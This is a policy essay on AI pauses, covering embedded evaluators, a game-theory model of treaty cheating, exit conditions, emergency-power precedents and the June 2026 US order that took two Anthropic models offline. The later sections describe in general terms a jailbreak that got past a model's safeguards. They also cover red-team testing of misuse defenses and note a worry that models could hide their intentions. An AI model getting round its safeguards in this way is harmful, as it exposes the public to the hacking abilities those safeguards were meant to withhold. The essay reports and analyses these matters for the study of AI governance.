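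Even so, access to private data let METR reach conclusions that outsiders could not have reached without it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

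METR could publish that disagreement, but it couldn't order Anthropic to act on it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) thinks the comparison fails. A bank supervisor works for an agency that can fine the bank or order it to stop a practice, and the bank can't remove the supervisor. METR has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges adds that METR is understaffed and that, as METR itself disclosed, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is much more enthusiastic about the idea, but it also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the evaluators' findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

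The objection is right about enforcement, but a government could give the evaluators legal backing without changing their daily work. It could pay them from public funds, let an agency act on their findings and forbid companies to expel them. Starting with observers would then have been useful practice.

### Why an agreement may weaken with time

Inspections deter cheating only if they find it while the other side can still respond. The economist Li Gan modelled this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) for a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, both countries stop improving their AI but keep building data centres, and their computing power doubles every six months.

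If the follower starts cheating on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months rather than six to overtake the leader, because much of its progress has come from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as it catches up. The leader has those 12 months, called the response window, to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

Gan gives each country a score for every outcome. Survival is worth 1 and control of advanced AI is worth 4, of which each country expects half unless it cheats successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. So:

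- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Cheat and get away with it: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Wait while the other cheats: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Each country gains 1.5 when both pause instead of racing, but each could gain a further 0.7 by cheating undetected. Monitoring has to remove that temptation. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect an ongoing violation, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that a cheat escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−mw). A cheat who is caught ends up in a race, so cheating does not pay if:

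3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which works out as:

m × w ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.383

Monitoring also reduces each country's 1.5 gain from the agreement by 27 × *m*. Neither country will accept a net loss, so *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this maximum gives a shortest workable window of 6.89 months.

The window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. A follower that begins cheating later has more chips to cheat with, so it can catch up faster even though its AI is no closer to the leader's. Once the window falls below 6.89 months, at month 18.9 of the pause, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

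Small changes to the example move that date a long way:

| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
| --- | --- |
| None | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it can't start |
| Leader needs two months to restart | month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | month 25.5 |
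| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | it can't start |

The 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. Gan chose the scores for illustration, and no evidence supports the values for survival and control. Gan also assumes that inspectors' findings are true and public, and fixes the leader's opportunity to cheat at a 12-month window. Gan treats being overtaken as decisive, although in the example a leader that waited out the full three-year pause would still reach the most advanced AI first. Even when both countries would be willing to keep the agreement, they might race because each expects the other to.

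Deterrence in the model is also weaker than it sounds. At the start, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three.

The threat to restart may not be credible either. If a race were very likely to end in catastrophe, a leader that caught its rival cheating might prefer to keep waiting. When Gan used the much higher risks from the scenario behind the model, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, cooperation was possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating, because the leader would not respond to it.

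The general point is more convincing than any of the dates. The window shrinks because computing power grows, so an agreement that also limited the number of chips would make it shrink more slowly, and one that held computing power constant would stop it from shrinking.

### Keeping the breakout time long

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this approach. Breakout time there meant how long Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated it at two or three months. Iran agreed to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges and give up nearly all its enriched uranium, which raised the breakout time to about a year. The limits could work without making a bomb impossible, as long as other countries had time to notice and respond.

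For AI, breakout time would be how long a party that broke the pause would need to gain a decisive advance. Some supporters of a pause want the permitted level of AI set so that a well-equipped violator would be two or three years from dangerous abilities. They ask for more than the one year used for Iran because AI progress is harder to predict. A model halfway to dangerous abilities can speed up the remaining work, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help anyone make the rest. If the estimate were three years, it could be two years too long and still leave one.

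A pause body could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips or weaker models. If someone published a method that made training much more efficient, the body would tighten one of these limits, and might have to order companies to delete their best models. Adjustable limits fit Gan's result better than a fixed limit does, because they would tighten as the danger of a sudden advance grew.

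But nobody can measure an AI programme's breakout time as inspectors measured Iran's uranium. The body would have to estimate which model and how many chips a secret team would have, and how fast the team could work. These estimates would be as open to favouritism as those under a cap on risk. An official who wanted to ruin a company could estimate a short breakout time and have the company's most valuable model destroyed.

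The Iran deal also shows that verification alone can't hold an agreement together. International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year.

### Penalties, from diplomacy to disruption

Under the MIRI draft, members would respond to a violation in stages, starting with a dispute-resolution process to avoid unnecessary retaliation. They could then apply diplomatic pressure, followed by economic sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the offending project. From the start, countries outside the agreement would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. To make accusations easier to prove, the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build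 superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues are vague about the most severe responses. AI Frontiers is more specific. If a rival refused inspections, a country could sabotage key chip suppliers, corrupt the rival's training data, or attack its chips with something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges. Between nuclear powers, any of these could start a much larger conflict.

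The lower steps, by contrast, are slow. The UN Security Council first sanctioned Iran over its nuclear programme in 2006, nine years before the deal. In Gan's example, the leader has a year at most. Sanctions would probably come too late to stop a forbidden project, but they could still discourage a country from starting one, especially if members had agreed in advance exactly what would follow.

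The ladder also works better against weak violators than strong ones. The United States and China together could cut off almost any other country's supply of chips. If one of them cheated, the other could punish it mainly by restarting its own development, which would end the pause. Enforcement is much easier within a single country, because the government can fine a company, shut down its data centres or prosecute its managers.

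### Who controls the evidence

Every step on the ladder depends on a finding that somebody broke the rules. A pause body has to take most of these findings on trust, because its members can't count the chips or read the code themselves. Someone who controls the inspection data can therefore distort the body's decisions without bribing or threatening its members.

In Gan's model, a little interference is enough to stop monitoring from deterring violations. Suppose the two countries pay for as much monitoring as they are willing to, but an official friendly to the follower quietly discards half the findings about it. In the first month of the pause, the follower's chance of being caught in time would be about 28%, below the 32% needed to deter it, but the leader would still believe the inspections worked and keep paying for them.

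An official could also invent findings. A false report that a rival had crossed a threshold could trigger sanctions or give a government an excuse to leave the pause. If the inspectors' evidence were secret, the accused would struggle to rebut it. But publishing the evidence could reveal how to build better models, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence.

The six methods that Baker and colleagues describe offer some protection, because anyone hiding a violation would have to defeat every method that might reveal it. But if the chip counts, sensor readings and whistleblowers' reports all went to one office, a corrupt official there could suppress them together. In the MIRI draft, the executive council appoints the director-general, and any council member can veto the decisions of the technical body that coordinates verification.

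## How would a pause end, and how is a temporary power kept temporary?

Inspectors can report whether companies are keeping to a pause, but somebody else has to decide when it should end, and few people have worked out how to make that decision. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in eight arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. He found that none of them had criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit rules cover a member that wants to leave before then.

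That gap does little harm in a ban on germ weapons, because hardly anyone wants to make them again. But most supporters of an AI pause want the benefits of advanced AI eventually, so they need an exit condition, meaning a finding, date or vote that relaxes or ends the pause.

### Choosing an exit condition

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power for training a model, and would relax the pause by raising the cap in steps. He puts each possible exit condition through four tests:

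- Accuracy: does it come true when the danger has really fallen, and only then?
- Verifiability: can everyone agree on whether it has come true?
- Sovereignty: does it leave a plausible way out for a government that changes its mind?
- Precedent: has something like it worked in an earlier agreement?

Accurate conditions for ending a pause are usually hard to verify. Anyone can tell when five years have passed, but five years may not be enough to make AI safe. Progress in alignment research matters much more, but experts will argue about how much there has been. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Verifiability should rank higher when people are trying to corrupt the decision, because vague conditions leave room for favouritism, as subjective risk assessments do.

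Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the condition for ending the pause, regardless of its purpose, while others may spend money to prolong the pause after AI could safely advance. A leading company might do so to protect its position, or a country might do so to gain time to catch up.

| Exit condition | Accuracy, as Finke rates it | How to meet it on paper | How to block it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
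| None; all members must agree to end the pause | Medium | Win over every government | Withhold one government's consent |
| Fixed term | Low | Wait | Win a vote to extend |
| Approval by an expert council | High | Get friendly experts appointed | Appoint experts whom nothing would satisfy |
| Technical milestone | High | Build a system that passes the test and little else | Choose a milestone nobody can reach |
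| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Hide incidents | Cause one |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Set one up in name only | Refuse to join |

Whether a system meets a technical milestone depends on how hard the testers try, so these milestones are less objective than they look. Finke describes a test of one AI system's defences against misuse. In about 3,000 hours, no tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people got harmful answers to all ten within five days. A pause body that had accepted the earlier result would have ended the pause by relying on defences that didn't hold.

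A milestone can also be too hard to meet. Some researchers want developers to prove mathematically that a system cannot cause harm, which many in the field consider impossible in practice. A government that wanted a permanent ban could back this condition and still call the result a pause.

Finke would therefore postpone the choice. He borrows the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the ozone layer two years before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. AI moves too fast for the limits to wait, so Finke would impose them at once and postpone only the exit condition. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

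As long as every member must agree, a member government that wants to resume development can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to run out. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could decide instead. That would remove the veto, but a powerful country outside the subset would have less reason to sign.

### Leaving early

Finke would also let a member withdraw after an "extraordinary event", with four months' notice. The event he has in mind is a country outside the agreement getting enough chips for a training run at the cap and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest builders so far have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so a member with a longer notice period could still be waiting to resume when the outsider was ready to train. Four months is short for a treaty. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements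 in an earlier study required more notice.

The calculation assumes that members spot the construction on the day it starts. More generally:

longest safe notice = outsider's building time − time taken to notice

If members took two months to notice, the notice period should be two months. The outsider would still need weeks or months to train a model, which would give members some extra time, but faster construction would use it up.

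A short notice period also helps a member that simply wants to leave, because each government decides for itself what counts as extraordinary. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing terrorists and rogue states. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing American hostility, and many members still don't recognise its withdrawal. Finke would drop the clause altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

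### Would a temporary pause become permanent?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) feared that governments would never let a pause end. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that they would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no predictable end date. He defined advanced AI as systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work.

Barnett thinks governments would extend a pause by default because nobody can prove a new system safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. A longer pause would also build up more compute overhang, and officials who feared the resulting jump in capabilities would delay the restart again. People who feared for their jobs or disliked change would also defend the pause.

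Barnett also expects enforcement to become more oppressive. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips eleven times more expensive, the cost of training would fall back to its original level within a decade. He thinks governments would probably need a global police state to keep a pause going for more than a few decades. A commenter on the essay replied that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause first. That is plausible, and if so, a very long pause is more likely to collapse than to last forever.

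However, an extension isn't always a failure. If researchers still can't tell whether a more capable model would be safe, extending the pause is what its supporters intended. The danger is that the pause body keeps extending it after the reason for it has gone, and Barnett's main example doesn't quite show that. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium that became part of a complete phase-out of nuclear power. But an earlier government had already legislated for a phase-out in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, suspended that extension after Fukushima, and won parliament's approval for the phase-out a few months later. The moratorium gave way to a policy that many German politicians had wanted for years, rather than becoming permanent unnoticed. The moratorium on commercial whaling, still in force after four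 decades, is a better example for Barnett.

Barnett acknowledges that other pauses ended quickly, including one on gain-of-function research, in which scientists deliberately make germs more transmissible or more deadly. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Steenhuysen's *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (2017) traced the halt to safety breaches at federal laboratories handling anthrax and avian flu. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause in December 2017, after 38 months.

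The pause ended because HHS, the US health department, had adopted a way to review risky proposals one at a time, not because anyone had proved the experiments safe. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts welcomed this, but that some thought it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. In both countries, officials replaced the pause with a policy they had ready. An AI pause with no successor policy would be harder to end, which supports David Manheim's view in the 2023 debate that governments should use a pause to build an agency for examining models.

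The American case was also much easier than AI would be. A single government controlled the pause, which covered only public money, and no company stood to gain a fortune when it ended. Even so, the new review was weak because the agency that wanted to fund an experiment also decided whether it was risky enough to refer to the department. An AI regulator that let companies decide which of their own models needed examining would have the same problem.

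### Emergencies that never end

States of emergency offer a much longer record of supposedly temporary powers. The writer Becky Little recounts that in the early 1970s a US Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and added a sunset clause, under which each new emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it.

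The sunset clause leaves renewal to the president, who holds the emergency powers, and presidents have found renewal easy. The emergency over Iran that began during the hostage crisis of November 1979 was 46 years old when Trump (2025) renewed it for another year, explaining that relations had "not yet normalized". In 2018 the president renewed another Iranian emergency, from 1995, even though it had technically lapsed two months earlier, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Other emergencies have ended, including the one over apartheid South Africa after six years and one over diamonds from Sierra Leone after three.

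Congress was supposed to check that person. The Act provides for each chamber to consider ending an emergency every six months, but both have treated this as optional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's signature. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling ended that power, according to Dayton's testimony to a House subcommittee, *There's Bipartisan Consensus on Reforming the National Emergency System*. The president can now continue an emergency with one signature and veto Congress's decision to end it, which Congress can override only with two thirds of both chambers.

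Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counted nine emergency declarations in the first eight months of Trump's second term, and thinks almost all were meant to bypass Congress. House leaders blocked every attempt to end the emergencies. A 2019 bill with 18 Republican cosponsors in the Senate would have reversed the default by ending any emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) noted that 34 emergencies were in effect at the time.

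Legal limits don't always hold, either. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, covers 853 emergency declarations around the world and identifies 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. Governments broke the rules more often after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and autocracies did so more often than democracies. For emergencies over domestic events, unlawful declarations were also more likely in countries whose constitutions allowed emergencies on more grounds, so giving a government more lawful reasons to act evidently doesn't stop it from acting unlawfully. Countries with two legislative chambers had more unlawful declarations than those with one, perhaps because impatient leaders wanted to avoid the extra vote. These are all correlations and could have other causes.

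Wider emergency powers don't reliably produce better results either. Between 1990 and 2011, natural disasters in up to 122 countries killed more people, for a given number affected, where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. The pattern was the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so the powers themselves may not have caused the deaths. Still, it counts against giving a pause body every power it might conceivably need.

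### Making each renewal harder

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to give governments emergency powers without letting them keep those powers. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) would require rising majorities for renewal. The executive could act alone for a week, or two at most if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve two or three months. Further two-month extensions would need 60%, then 70%, then 80% for each one after that.

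Suppose that a president orders an AI pause on 1 January, that a legislature of 100 members is in session, and that its first approval lasts two months:

| Decision | Votes needed | The pause can run until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President's order, 1 January | none | 8 January |
| Vote on 8 January | 51 | 8 March |
| Vote on 8 March | 60 | 8 May |
| Vote on 8 May | 70 | 8 July |
| Vote on 8 July, and every two months after | 80 | two months after each vote |

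By July, 21 members can end the pause. A president who used it to punish a rival's company would need the support of much of the opposition within months, and would know this from the start. The schedule also makes it politically safer for cautious legislators to vote for the pause in January, when the public is frightened, because they can later argue that it has served its purpose. Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents, to stop the government from hiding embarrassing facts before each vote.

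South Africa has a milder version, in which every extension after the first needs a 60% vote. But the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, so it could have extended an emergency indefinitely without another party's help. Poland instead sets a fixed limit of 90 days plus one 60-day extension. Ackerman thinks a fixed limit invites lawlessness, because the state of emergency has to end even if the crisis hasn't.

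His own schedule has a similar problem when the danger lasts for years. A pause as long as the first stage of Finke's agreement would need 30 votes in five years, 27 of them requiring an 80% majority. Even if each of those 27 had a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance of passing them all would be only 25%. If the votes came once a year instead, only two would require 80%, and the chance of passing both would be 90%. But a bare majority could then keep an abusive pause going for a year.

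Ackerman designed his schedule of rising majorities for terrorism, where the need for emergency measures usually fades if no further attack comes. During an AI pause, the danger may grow with the overhang, but each extension would still need a larger majority. Ackerman also insisted that only an actual attack should start an emergency, since leaders can always point to secret reports of a threat. An AI pause that waited for a catastrophe could come too late, so its trigger would probably have to be a forecast or a test result, which is easier to manipulate.

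If a vote fails, Ackerman would require 80% support for a new emergency at first, 70% after two months, 60% after four and 50% after six. This is a sensible defence against a government that keeps declaring the same emergency. For AI, it would also give companies six months in which only a supermajority could stop them, long enough to pre-train a frontier model.

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objected that Ackerman's diagnosis of the problem rules out his remedy. Lawmakers setting up a pause would face a version of this difficulty. A frightened majority is unlikely to limit its own power, so they would have to agree on the schedule beforehand. A critic in The New York Review of Books pointed out that officials could keep claiming extraordinary powers under other laws. A president who lost the vote on an AI pause might still hold one company back with export controls or a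 competition inquiry.

### A date to wait for

Automatic expiry makes it harder for a government to keep the pause power, but it also lets every company know when the pause could end. Finke warns that developers who are confident that members won't renew the agreement can spend the pause preparing for a faster restart. Suppose a pause on training lasts two years, companies double their computing power every six months, and training methods improve threefold each year. Companies that saved all these gains would restart with the equivalent of 144 times the computing power they had when they stopped (16 times from chips, multiplied by nine from better methods). Limits on chips and research would reduce that jump but would require more inspectors.

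A known date also helps lobbyists, who can save their money for the weeks before the vote. Under Ackerman's schedule they need fewer legislators each time, so later votes are cheaper to buy. To end the pause, a company only has to persuade 21 members out of 100 that it has gone on long enough, even if nobody is persuaded that AI has become safe. If the rule counts absent members as opposed, the company can instead keep those 21 away.

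If the pause continued until somebody voted to end it, companies would have no fixed end date to prepare for, but anyone who wanted a permanent ban could get one by blocking the vote. Lawmakers can reduce both dangers by ending the pause gradually. If the limit on training compute tripled every six months from 10^24 FLOP, it would take two and a half years to pass 10^26. A company that had stockpiled chips couldn't use them all on the first day, and the pause body could stop the increases if a new model proved dangerous. Companies could lobby over each increase, but much less would be at stake than in a single vote on the whole pause.

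The gain-of-function case suggests that a pause could be followed by case-by-case review. When the pause expired, companies would have to apply for approval of each large training run. They would have less reason to simply wait out the pause, and the legislature could let it lapse without leaving the most dangerous projects unregulated. But if the reviewers approved almost nothing, the pause would in effect continue, with no further votes on whether to end it.

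## What happened when the US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later. This was the first time the US government had limited the release of a frontier model, and it acted without a law written for the purpose.

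The Commerce Department's order halted the release of two finished models by restricting who could use them, but it did not pause development. Anthropic could still train new models and sell its older ones. Unlike a ban on sales, the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Employees who were American citizens or permanent residents could still use the two models, including for research on their successors.

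### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the government had been in dispute since the winter. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred the armed forces, and contractors doing Pentagon work, from using its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never put that label on an American business before. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

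Relations improved in April, when Anthropic consulted the security agencies about Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. They worsened again when Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 organisations to the list of 111 that the government had approved for access. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut that company off when the government asked, but the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, according to Herrera and Nolan, who cite reporting in The Washington Post.

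### Less than four days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

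Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

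Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened civil and criminal penalties in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks called the order a reluctant step and denied that it was related to the Pentagon dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that White House officials described the order as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

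That evening, Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

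Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, conceded that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But when Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and two OpenAI models, all of them could do it.

Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what people defending their own systems would ask. The government had still given no official explanation when members of Congress demanded one six days later, according to Duncan (2026) in The Washington Post. The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious this particular flaw was.

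The hacking ability of the model behind Fable gave the government a better argument than the flaw did. By Anthropic's own account, the model was better at hacking than all but the most skilled people, and only the safeguards kept that ability from the public. An official could reasonably treat a small flaw in the safeguards as a sign of larger ones, especially since Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a jailbreak that worked on everything. But this was a reason not to release Fable at all, and the government had allowed the release three days earlier.

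### A letter that takes effect at once

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies immediately, whereas Commerce normally publishes a proposed rule and invites comments first. Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June.

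Lutnick cited two main provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence use the models would serve. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House asked whether Commerce had followed that section's interagency and public-notice process.

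Lawyers had a more basic doubt about whether using a model remotely is an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. So the order depended on whether Anthropic "releases" Fable when the model answers a question.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable probably isn't an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department explained that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. The department's most likely counterargument is that a foreign company could train its own model on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation.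 But the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

Alan Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, he thought there was at least a plausible legal framework, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. Lutnick's letter, which became public the day after Rozenshtein wrote, named the two models rather than any kind of answer. Rozenshtein also noted that in January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use. The members who voted for it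 presumably thought existing law did not cover this.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order struck down, The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, before any judge had decided whether it was legal.

### How access came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no AI company knows how to build. As Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #173*, a model that is good at repairing code must also be good at finding its flaws.

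The government eventually accepted less. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless programming work more often. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to roughly 100 vetted American institutions. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

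Anthropic meanwhile promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with the government's testers, computing power for the testers' research, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. The company said some of these were existing work and others were its own new proposals. It is unclear whether the government had demanded any of them. Maldonado (2026) objected in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the two sides had settled the matter in private letters, so other companies could not learn what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the officials.

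Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He called it a step towards objective standards for the whole industry (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). On 2 June Trump had ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" (S&P Global, 2026). The scheme is not fully voluntary if the official who oversees it can restrict a company's models as he restricted Anthropic's.

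### The order as a test of a pause power

Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models days before it forced two of Anthropic's models offline. Anthropic objected to the process. The table applies seven tests that a pause order should pass.

| Test | What happened in June | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Models offline within five hours of the letter | Passed |
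| Published standard | None, before or afterwards | Failed |
| Evidence | Given verbally, with no official explanation at the time | Failed |
| Equal treatment | An order against one company; a later agreement with OpenAI | Doubtful |
| Hearing | Telephone calls with the officials who wanted the models down | Weak |
| Appeal | A lawsuit, too slow to matter | Weak |
| End date | None; the order lasted until officials were satisfied | Failed |

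Some of the speed came from leaving out checks. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. But Commerce could have added most of the missing safeguards without delaying the order. It could have published a standard months earlier, included a page of evidence with the letter, and set a date for the order to expire. The speed also depended on Anthropic, which ran the models on computers it could control and obeyed within hours. If anyone could download a model's weights, its developer would not control all the computers running it and could not take it offline within hours.

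Officials have said so little about the evidence that it is difficult to assess. Kessler insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office. Yet Anthropic, the only source for this, says that researchers from that office tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is true, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate, although strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

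An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Judging models by their capability is defensible, and it would explain why only one company got a letter. But it is hard to reconcile with the stated reason for the order, a jailbreak that gave users nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that later in June OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model. So OpenAI also came under closer control, but it had the chance to agree to this before losing a product.

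Officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to act, while Anthropic's side says the 1 p.m. call came without warning and the caller gave no details of the threat. Even if the officials are right, Anthropic had no written case to respond to and no neutral party to hear its response. Maldonado would have used the existing process for software flaws, which is to tell the company in confidence what is wrong, give it a fixed time to patch the flaw, and escalate only if it fails. The government could also have restricted the models to vetted users from the start, as it did with Mythos two weeks later.

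The Pentagon case gives an idea of how long an appeal to the courts might take. Anthropic sued over the supply chain label on 9 March, and a judge in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days later, on 26 March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. That was unusually quick relief, but it still took almost as long as the whole June shutdown. The courts' fuller rulings came after 171 and 200 days.

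### Was it punishment?

Those two rulings conflict. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

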